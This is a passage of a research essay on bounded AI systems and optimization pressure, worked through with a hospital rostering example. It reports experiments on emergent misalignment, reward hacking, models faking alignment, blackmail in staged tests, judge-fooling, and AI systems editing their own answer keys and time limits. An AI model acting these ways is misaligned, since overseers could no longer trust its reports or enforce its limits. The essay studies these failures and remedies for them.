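Mateusz, in a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, treats each ability of an AI system as a separate dimension. Some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver the main benefits people expect from superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz expresses the hope behind premise 2 as a conjecture that a usable region lies between these two thresholds, where systems are very strong in some abilities and too weak in others to be dangerous. A "Bounded AI" is a system in that region whose large effects stay inside a chosen domain and obey certain constraints there.

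To show that a system qualifies, its designers have to say how large its effects could be inside and outside the domain, and how easily people could interrupt those effects in each case. The limits should be stricter outside the domain, where people usually have less control. Designers also have to understand a domain before they can set limits in it. Mateusz therefore excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, though some checkable parts of it might qualify.

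The examples vary in how plausible the separation is. A lab assistant that searches for drugs needs to understand research papers and design experiments, but it should not be good at modeling human psychology or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. That seems achievable, because drug research doesn't require skill at persuasion. The separation seems less plausible for a software engineering agent, which has to write secure programs without being able to insert a backdoor, because anyone who can recognize a backdoor has most of the knowledge needed to write one.

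Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" if its helpful abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones, and considers such domains common. They include medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems. This restricts the conjecture considerably, since these are some of the domains where people would benefit most.

Some of the evidence for the conjecture came from the uneven abilities of early 2025 models. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered PhD-level questions competently but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Mateusz acknowledged that this unevenness might not last, and general models have since become much broader, so this evidence is now weaker. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is better evidence because it is very useful and has no other abilities to remove. But a single success shows only that the region isn't empty, not that it contains systems for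 most of the work people want done.

One commenter on the post doubts that anyone can yet build a system that reasons very well in a narrow domain without also reasoning well about problems in general, such as how to take over the world. Minai (2025) goes further in *Bounded Alignment* and argues that even a robot waiter or nursing home attendant would need the full set of general abilities, including creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning, because without them it would keep making bad choices in unexpected situations and asking for instructions. But these jobs are done among people, where unexpected situations arise all day, so they resemble the supervisor's job much more than the solver's.

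The objection is more convincing for hard research, where a solver may have to invent new methods, as in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example. AlphaEvolve partly supports the objection, because it depends on general models to invent search methods and did much better with expert advice. On one problem, it was stuck until the mathematicians told it that a better construction was possible, and then it immediately made progress. However, the system didn't need general power to act, and a program could still score its results. The objection therefore counts mainly against limits on knowledge, and much less against limits on actions or the use of a checkable score.

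### Narrow training with broad effects

A designer who has to use a general model might try to make it narrow by training it on a single task. Experiments since 2025 suggest that this can change the model's behavior far outside the task.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

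Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment. Correct answers didn't cause misalignment, but wrong answers did in every field, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

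Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned, although a reward contains much less information than a written example. Its reasoning sometimes included references to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed the misalignment.

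This suggests that a model learns to give bad advice partly by becoming more like the sort of character who would give it. The character doesn't have to be malicious. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on outdated bird names led it to behave more generally as if it were the 19th century.

The basic result has held up. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series, and alignment fell in all four. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general. They found no strong example.

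The evidence on how well the remedies work is mixed. The OpenAI team reported that further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues added up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, and their models appeared aligned on the standard questions. But the models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training, such as one that asked for the answer as a Python string.

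Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if the prompt contained a coding cue, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even in mixtures with up to 90% insecure code. In another test, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was ordinary recipes. GPT-4o then answered safely when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A hospital could therefore test its model thoroughly on general questions and miss a problem that appears only in questions about rosters.

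### When a flawed score does the training

The examples in these experiments were intentionally bad, and a hospital wouldn't deliberately collect such examples. But a flawed score can accidentally produce them by rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes, which researchers call reward hacking.

In a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about possible hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to hack the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still hacks, but it no longer learns to associate hacking with generally bad behavior.

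Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack were hacking almost every time. They measured misalignment by having an AI auditor probe the model and by placing it in two staged situations, one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. The hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

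They also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behavior. The model endorsed this view when questioned, even under pressure. But after learning to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. So what a model says about a behavior is a poor guide to how training on that behavior will change the model.

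Other results are mixed. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can leave hidden triggers, including prompts that merely resemble the inoculation prompt or have the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. When the OpenAI team studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, it found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task.

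The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. If that is right, training on a flawed score can itself undo the limit on a model's knowledge, because the model shifts from working on rosters to working on whatever scores them.

A conventional roster solver doesn't have this problem, since it has no wider behavior for training to change. A hospital that wants a general model's ingenuity could have the model write a solver, review the code, and then run the solver without the model. Google did something similar with a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for its data centers. The rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it. The hospital would still have to define a good roster for its solver.

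## How strong selection passes through a tool's outputs

Suppose the hospital's solver only draws up rosters, and its supervisor never aims for more than a good-enough one. Premise 3 can still fail, because the supervisor chooses only among rosters the solver has already selected.

Suppose the solver ranks a million rosters by a score S = V + E, where V is a roster's true value and E is the error in measuring it. V and E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. S then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of a million draws lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the top roster scores about 1.41 × 4.86, or 6.9. V and E vary equally, so on average each supplies half of any high score, and the roster the hospital gets has a true value of about 3.4.

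Now let the supervisor pick at random from a list of the solver's best rosters.

| Length of the list | Bits of pressure | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

When the supervisor picks at random from the solver's ten best rosters, it removes about 3.3 of the 20 bits of selection. The solver has already applied the other 16.7 bits in making the list. In the earlier example, the 100 cheapest of a million rosters are dangerous, so a random pick from the ten cheapest is always dangerous. A threshold does no better. If the supervisor accepts any roster that scores at least 2 and the solver sends only its top roster, the supervisor accepts that one.

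So either the solver's own search has to be mild, or the supervisor has to judge the rosters by a check that is independent of the solver's score. How much this matters depends on the errors. In the table, harder selection always gives the hospital a better roster, though not as good as it looks.

### The optimizer's curse

The gap between 6.9 and 3.4 is an example of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one is probably too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for options whose true values are all zero. With three options, the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with 30 it is about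 two. With a million, it would be 4.86.

The winner's curse in auctions is the same effect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom experiments in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. If some bidders are more biased than others, the auction selects for bias as well as bad luck. A hospital that takes the cheapest of several tools' proposals has the same problem, since that proposal may come from the tool that leaves out the most.

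Accepting an option that is good enough doesn't avoid the curse. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) describes how the same overvaluation occurs whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. In the roster example, a roster picked at random from those scoring at least 2 has an average true value of only 1.3.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be, which here means halving every score. The supervisor then correctly expects 3.4 from the top roster, but it still chooses that roster because the ranking stays the same. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the correction removes the predictable disappointment but doesn't necessarily lead to a better result.

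Allowing for noise can change the choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60, but each holds 45 coins. Someone who allows for the noise takes the box labeled 50. Similarly, a supervisor should distrust an unusual roster with a very high score more than a familiar one with a good score. But it needs to know how large the error is for each kind of roster, and the hospital has no records of the kinds that nobody has worked.

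### When a few errors are huge

Suppose a gap in the payroll data makes ten of the million rosters look 15 points better than they are. These ten fill the top of the ranking, with an average score of 15 and an average true value of zero. Picking at random from the top ten is then as bad as taking the top-scoring one. If the supervisor picked at random from the top 1,000 instead, it would choose one of the ten only 1% of the time and still average about 2.4 in true value.

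This is a simple stand-in for a heavy-tailed error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a version that applies directly to a satisficer picking at random among acceptable options. If error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back toward the average for all options. With a high enough threshold, the hospital's roster would be, on average, about as good as a random one.

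The same paper looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, although one result on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence about a payroll database.

A bounded score helps. If the solver counts any score above 4.4 as 4.4, roughly 1,000 rosters tie for first place, and a random tie-break picks one of the ten bad ones about 1% of the time. The hospital gives up about a third of the true value it could get from a solver with no such errors. The random tie-break is essential, because a solver that used the uncapped score to break ties would again pick one of the ten bad rosters.

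### Tools rewarded for acceptance

A conventional solver's objective doesn't depend on what the supervisor does with its roster. But a hospital might use a general model to propose rosters and retrain it on which ones the supervisor accepts. This training rewards acceptance, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake the supervisor makes consistently.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models to solve grade-school math problems, rewarding answers that another model judged correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. Training the same model on correctness instead raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were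 fluent. One was correct at every step until it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Within a family of models, the larger judge was fooled less. The judge that was fooled most came to accept 100% of a smaller model's answers, although only 2% were correct.

Which mistakes a tool learns depends on both how often it makes them and how often the judge accepts them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that sometimes marked worthless answers as correct, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest product was the first to take hold. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those runs.

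For example, suppose 2% of proposed rosters count on-call nights as rest, and the supervisor misses this 10% of the time. Another 0.1% carry a false note that the head nurse has approved them, and the supervisor believes the note 90% of the time. The on-call trick produces two undeserved acceptances per 1,000 rosters and the false note only 0.9, so the tool would probably learn the on-call trick first. If that trick is blocked, the tool may learn the next one instead. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, in three of four runs their method correctly predicted which pattern would come first. Even without a fix, a pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over later.

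The original model almost never wrote the worthless answers, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce some. Without that step, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps, which is a short run. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. A hospital that asks for ordinary savings should therefore see less exploitation than one that asks for savings nobody has achieved.

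The judge can also be a person. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from AI research. In one well-known experiment, people watched video clips of a robotic claw and chose those where it seemed closest to grasping an object. The claw learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

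Several of the other cases have the same structure:

- *A misled labeler.* One language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first added comments claiming skills that the code didn't use, and the second copied the claims. The archive filled up with puzzles that only looked varied.
- *A fooled safety classifier.* An automated search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely also found prompts that made the classifier call safe responses unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses, which held up better.
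- *A hallucinated goal.* In the game NetHack, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat a mold that causes hallucinations and wait until some monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success accepted this.

Earlier learning methods hadn't discovered the NetHack trick, and the researchers suspected that their method found it because it explored more effectively. So a test that worked for last year's tool may not work for this year's. The collection was chosen for surprising cases and can't show how common they are, but it includes human judges, learned judges and ordinary programs.

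### Search by repeated calls

A supervisor can also end up running a search if it keeps rejecting rosters and asking for new ones. Suppose the managers want savings so large that only one in 1,000 of the solver's rosters would deliver them without exhausting anyone. The supervisor's check passes every good roster and wrongly passes 2% of the bad ones. The supervisor accepts the first roster that passes, which takes 48 calls to the solver on average.

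*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the chance that an accepted answer is bad, where α is the share of answers that are good and ε is the rate at which the check passes bad ones:

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, 95% of the rosters that pass the check are bad. If half of the solver's rosters were good, only 2% would be, with an equally accurate check. The supervisor never looks for the best roster, but because it keeps asking until one passes, in the first case it usually accepts a bad roster that the check missed. Even if no good roster exists, 100 calls have an 87% chance of producing a roster that passes.

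*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that if a system repeatedly tests changes to itself and its standard for acceptance doesn't rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, a long enough series of worthless candidates will almost surely get one accepted. Similarly, Stroebl and colleagues, cited in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), found that when imperfect tests decide which program to keep, the best number of attempts is often small.

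The search becomes more powerful when the supervisor revises its request. After a few failures, it might ask the solver to count on-call nights as rest, or to exempt agency nurses from the limit on consecutive shifts. Each change may sound reasonable, but a supervisor that keeps trying variations is searching for a wording under which the rules no longer restrict the schedule. If it saves the wording that succeeds and reuses it every month, a request that passed once by luck will shape every later schedule.

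This has happened in commercial software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated loop that revised a model's instructions and kept the revisions that scored well with a judge. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change. The developers also tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions over six rounds of comparison with labeled examples, but this did not solve the problem.

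### Weights, selection and prompts

A tool can therefore reach a misleading score through training, selection among many candidates, or revised instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three in an example small enough to calculate exactly, with two flawed scores and five possible outputs (five kinds of roster, for instance).

| Output | How common | True value | Score A | Score B |
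|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare outputs, and score B overrates the most common one. The average true value is 0.31 without any optimization, and the next table shows how it changes as optimization increases. Wahi uses a flexible shift in the probabilities as a simple mathematical stand-in for training, and a more restricted shift as a stand-in for prompts.

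| Method | With score A | With score B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection (best of n) | Peaks at 0.68 with 8 draws, then falls toward 0.10 | 0.18 with 2 draws, below 0.01 with 8 |
| Training | Peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Ends at 0.09 |
| Prompts | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

With score A, eight draws is the best setting, and 100 draws give 0.29, slightly worse than no selection. With score B, even two draws do harm, and eight do much more. The restricted prompt method looks safest of the three under score A, but under score B it does almost as much damage as selection. Wahi concludes that no method is always the safest, because the outcome depends on which errors each can reach.

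The example shows that limiting how far a tool moves from ordinary behavior protects only against errors that are rare in ordinary behavior. If planners often draw up rosters that look cheap because they leave out the cost of sick leave, even a very mild search will find plenty of them. The example contains no language model, so it doesn't show how often real scores resemble A or B.

### Hidden costs that add up across tools

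A hospital would use more than one tool. Suppose a ward can cope with a busy night if it has a spare nurse, a spare bed or a spare day of supplies, and each is missing on 10% of nights, independently of the others. All three are then missing on one night in 1,000.

The roster solver then saves money by leaving the ward without a spare nurse on half of all nights. Tested alone, it raises the risk of having no reserve to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one night in 200, which the managers may accept. A bed-planning tool and a purchasing tool make the same cuts to beds and supplies, and each also passes when tested alone. With all three running, the ward has no reserve on 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of nights, or one in eight. If a shared forecast leads all three to cut back on the same nights, the share rises to one in two.

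The tools' scores don't include this cost, either individually or when added together. A supervisor that approves each proposal separately would see three acceptable savings. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, points out more generally that evaluating a model alone can't establish how a system containing it will behave. Wahi adds that tools can amplify one another's errors when they work in sequence. Revised instructions may make a misleading kind of output more common, selection may then favor it, and training on the selected outputs may make it permanent, though each step can look like a small change.

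### What the remedies cost

A short program can recalculate the wage bill and the hours of rest from the roster itself, ignoring the tool's own figures. This takes little work and would catch the on-call trick if the work rules define rest properly. The program has to run where the tool can't reach it. Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

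Even a perfect proof covers only what the specification contains, and nobody has a specification for patient safety. A checker that looks for flaws without proving anything gives less assurance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one AI system to look for flaws in economic proofs written by another. The checker raised false alarms that a person had to sort through, and an error shared by both systems would have gone unnoticed.

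A supervisor can use a second score that is hidden from the tool. In the example where the solver ranks a million rosters by V + E, suppose the supervisor scores the ten best again, with a new error of the same size, and picks the one with the highest second score. The average true value of its pick rises from 3.2 to about 3.8, compared with 3.4 for the solver's top-ranked roster. If the solver could optimize the average of both scores directly, the result would be about 4.0, so hiding the second score lowers the average true value by about 0.2.

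In return, the hospital gets a warning when something is badly wrong. When the ten best rosters come from the gap in the payroll data, their second scores average zero instead of 3.2. A solver that optimized the average of both scores would still choose one of these rosters, because an error of 15 in one score adds 7.5 to the average.

The benefit depends on the second score having different errors from the first. The hospital could use a model of sleep and fatigue, or ask a head nurse to rate ten rosters, but a second language model might share the first one's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one kind of judge learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored well on a widely used benchmark with a different judge.

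The second score also becomes less hidden each time the hospital uses it. An accept-or-reject decision can reveal up to one bit, so in principle 20 decisions could single out one roster in a million. Wahi recommends keeping some test cases completely out of the loop. He also describes "canaries", which are cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A tool that gives that answer has probably seen the answer key.

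A capped search, in which the solver draws only 1,000 random rosters and returns the best, applies 10 bits of selection instead of 20. The average true value falls from 3.4 to 2.3, but the chance of drawing any of the ten rosters that exploit the payroll gap is only 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise suggests that it is sometimes safer to optimize only up to a quantile. Such limits protect against rare errors, but not common ones like those in score B.

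A time limit can't reliably replace a limit on the number of candidates, because an efficient solver may find the cheapest of a million rosters in under a second without trying them one by one. The tool must also be unable to change the limit. Dharna and colleagues describe an automated research system that hit a two-hour limit on its experiments and, instead of making its code faster, edited the code to extend the limit.

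*Few and plain outputs.* The researchers with the mislabeled puzzles solved their problem by showing the labeler only the code, without comments. A hospital could likewise accept only a table of names and shifts, which would leave no place for the false note about the head nurse. It would also leave no place for an honest explanation, such as a warning that the roster relies on a nurse who is about to retire. Plain output doesn't reduce the selection in the roster itself, since a table of shifts can still hold the worst of a million rosters. With the claw, the remedy was to give the judges more information. The two fixes are compatible if the supervisor gets more information about the roster's effects and less commentary from the tool.

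Removing a possible action can also work, once someone knows which one to remove. In another of the anecdotes, a controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and successfully retrained it. But they discovered the strain by running the controller on a real reactor, and a hospital would want to find out about fatigue before real use.

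*Limits on repeated calls.* If the supervisor in the 48-call example may call the solver only five times, its chance of getting a bad roster drops from 95% to about 10%. In nine cases out of ten it gets no roster and has to go back to the managers. This is inconvenient, but the managers learn that their savings target is probably unrealistic. The limit has to cover every wording of the same request, across sessions and wards, or the supervisor can start again with a fresh allowance. The limit doesn't help if the solver has already applied 20 bits of selection in the first call.

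Someone can check the three tools' combined plans against a rule that the ward must have a spare nurse, a spare bed or a spare day of supplies every night. Gopinath develops a formal version in which several components can take a step together only if each one allows it and a parent process confirms that their shared conditions hold. A computer-checked proof shows that these local checks guarantee the specified behavior of the whole system. For the guarantee to cover real software, someone would have to prove separately that the software matches the mathematical model.

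A joint check can also block useful work, because a system that refuses every proposal never breaks a rule. Gopinath therefore wants specifications to list what the system must be able to do as well as what it may not do. For the hospital, this means that at least one roster the managers can afford must pass the check. Someone also has to realize that nurses, beds and supplies can substitute for one another before anyone can write the rule.

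## How training on results makes the supervisor a stronger optimizer

Capping the solver's search and checking its rosters limits the pressure that reaches the supervisor through its tools. Pressure can also reach it through its own training. If developers reward a supervisor for final results, training strengthens whatever choices and wordings raise the score, even if the supervisor never searches for the best roster itself. This happens in three steps:

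1. *The supervisor makes a series of decisions.* It picks a tool, words a request, reads the answer, and either accepts it or tries again.
2. *One score covers the whole series.* A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs several attempts at the same task and gives each attempt a credit of (R − mean)/(standard deviation), where R is its reward. Every decision in the attempt gets the same credit, because the algorithm can't tell which ones helped.
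3. *Training repeats.* Each update makes the decisions in high-scoring attempts a little more likely, and the next attempts start from there.

Suppose a supervisor makes eight attempts at a roster. Seven save $10,000. In the eighth, the supervisor happens to ask the solver to count on-call nights as rest, which saves $12,000. That attempt gets a credit of 2.65, and the others get −0.38 each. The credits would be the same if the eighth attempt had saved $10,001, because the formula only compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Training therefore favors attempts that save more than the others, however much they all save.

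If the supervisor uses that wording 1% of the time at first and each round of training doubles the odds, it will use the wording 56% of the time after seven rounds and 91% after ten. The training process does this optimizing, without the supervisor ever comparing wordings or looking for a loophole. The supervisor writes one request a month and accepts the first adequate roster, so someone who inspects its decisions one by one sees a mild agent.

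### Three systems trained on results

Developers already train coordinating models this way. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) describes an orchestrator, a model that assigns parts of a job to other models and tools. It was built at NVIDIA from a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and can call web search, code interpreters and much stronger models over up to 50 turns. *JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng et al., 2026) presents a language model designed for safety, along with an orchestrator that decides whether a task needs one model, one agent or a team. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi et al., 2025) presents a way to tune every part of a multi-part system, including its instructions, model weights and choice of models, to improve the final score.

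| System | What training rewards | Reported gain | Safety measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra | A correct answer, then low cost, speed and the user's preferred tools | 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 30.6% for the untrained model with the same tools; average cost down from 27.6 to 9.2 cents | None in the main evaluation |
| JT-Safe-V2's orchestrator | Task success, minus cost and delay | Average score of 70.1, against 68.6 for the best single model, at 31% lower cost | Only for the underlying language model |
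| Optimas | The final score of the whole system | 11.92% better on average than the best alternative method, over five tasks | None in the main experiments |

ToolOrchestra's reward has no level that counts as good enough. An attempt with a wrong answer gets a reward of 0. Among attempts at the same task, the cheapest scores 1 for cost and the most expensive scores 0, and the user's preferences determine how much the cost score counts. If eight correct attempts cost between 9.0 and 9.1 cents, training still favors the one that cost 9.0 cents.

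The published training formula discourages large changes in any one update, but it has no term that keeps the model close to its original version. If each update makes an action 20% more likely, 26 updates make it more than 100 times as likely, which exceeds the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer.

In JT-Safe-V2, training penalizes the language model for breaking safety guidelines, and the model does well on about 20 safety benchmarks. The orchestrator's reward contains no safety term, and Feng and colleagues tested its routing only on mathematics, coding, factual questions and cost. The orchestrator can also send work to other companies' models, which the tests of JT-Safe-V2 don't cover.

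When this orchestrator uses a team, it earns an extra reward for each completed subtask. If each subtask added 0.1 and success added 1 (invented numbers), the orchestrator could earn as much by splitting a job into ten easy subtasks and completing them as by solving the job. The cost and delay penalties discourage this, and Feng and colleagues don't report that it happened, but outcome training could teach the orchestrator to exploit this kind of loophole.

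Optimas shows most clearly how a final score can change the parts of a system. A language model learns a local reward for each part by predicting which of two outputs will lead to a better final result. It is right 78% of the time on average. In a question-answering system, the final score was F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer. The local reward came to favor short outputs, and the optimized instructions for one part limited the length of its answers.

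Short answers are harmless, but the same method could turn a bounded tool into part of a larger optimizer. If a hospital tuned its roster system this way, with wage cost as the final score, the part that forecasts patient numbers would score better for low forecasts, since these lead to cheaper rosters. It would still produce forecasts, but training would optimize them to reduce the wage bill.

Wu and colleagues say in their ethics statement that aligning local and global objectives doesn't weaken existing safeguards, but their main experiments measure only task performance. None of the three papers reports that its system learned a harmful strategy. Most of the papers' tasks have checkable answers, so a higher score usually means better work, but a hospital's results are much harder to score.

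### Training on the tools' solutions

Optimization pressure can shape a supervisor even if nobody rewards it for results. Developers often fine-tune general models on good solutions, and strong tools are an obvious source of them. If the hospital trains its supervisor on the solver's cheapest rosters, the supervisor learns to treat those rosters as normal. It may then stop flagging long runs of night shifts, leaving the hospital without an independent check on the solver's mistakes.

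JT-Safe-V2's training includes a related loop. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce a stronger "expert" version of their model, then had it answer each question in a set of training examples several times. They removed the questions it never answered correctly, treating them as noise or probable labeling errors, and gave more weight to those it answered correctly only some of the time. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it can't distinguish a question with a bad answer key from one the expert reliably gets wrong, so it may remove the examples that would have corrected the expert.

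The finished model's good safety results suggest that the loop did no obvious damage. But those benchmarks mostly test how a model responds to harmful or misleading requests, so they wouldn't show whether this one had inherited the expert's shortcuts. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that training on flawed solutions can change a model's behavior far outside the task.

### Penalties for straying from a base model

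The usual restraint on outcome training is the penalty mentioned earlier, which keeps a trained model close to its starting point. Training then maximizes

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the base model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy:

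π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Training multiplies the base model's probability of each output by an amount that grows exponentially with that output's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

This is the trained counterpart of quantilizing, except that a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its cutoff by the same amount. In the earlier example, four rosters had base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, the penalized model is milder than a 0.1-quantilizer, picking the cheapest roster 29% of the time rather than 50%.

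Suppose planners also draw up a fifth roster once in a million times, and a payroll bug gives it a reward of 20. The quantilizer picks it at most once in 100,000 times, but the penalized model picks it 99% of the time. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 3 would prevent this, because no roster could then become more than e³, or about 20, times as likely as it was before training.

The base model has to stay fixed, as a quantilizer's base distribution does. When Feng and colleagues trained JT-Safe-V2's language model, they periodically updated the reference model to keep performance from stagnating. If training reaches the best policy each time and the reward stays the same, k rounds, each with an updated reference, have the same effect as one round with the penalty divided by k. In the four-roster example, the probability of the cheapest roster would rise from 29% after the first round to 98%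 after the fifth.

The heavy-tail failure that Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) can occur even with a fixed reference. Suppose one in every t² outputs scores above t, and training raises their frequency to 10/t. The average score then rises by at least about 10. With t = 1,000, the extreme outputs go from one in a million to one in 100, but the divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00015 nats, so the penalty almost disappears while the gain in score remains. If the tail fell exponentially instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

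The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that a real reward model rated unusually highly. Outputting their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026, so this strategy would be useless against that model. The later rent-seeking experiments, where quality levelled off, suggest the same.

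These results are only partly reassuring about current reward models. The proof that penalties work with light tails assumes that the score's errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can also hide real differences. For example, a trading program with capped rewards can get the same score for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

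### When the base model is only an imitation

Even a penalty that works as intended keeps the supervisor close only to an imitation of people. Quantilizers have the same weakness. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a system could still act in ways those people would never choose.

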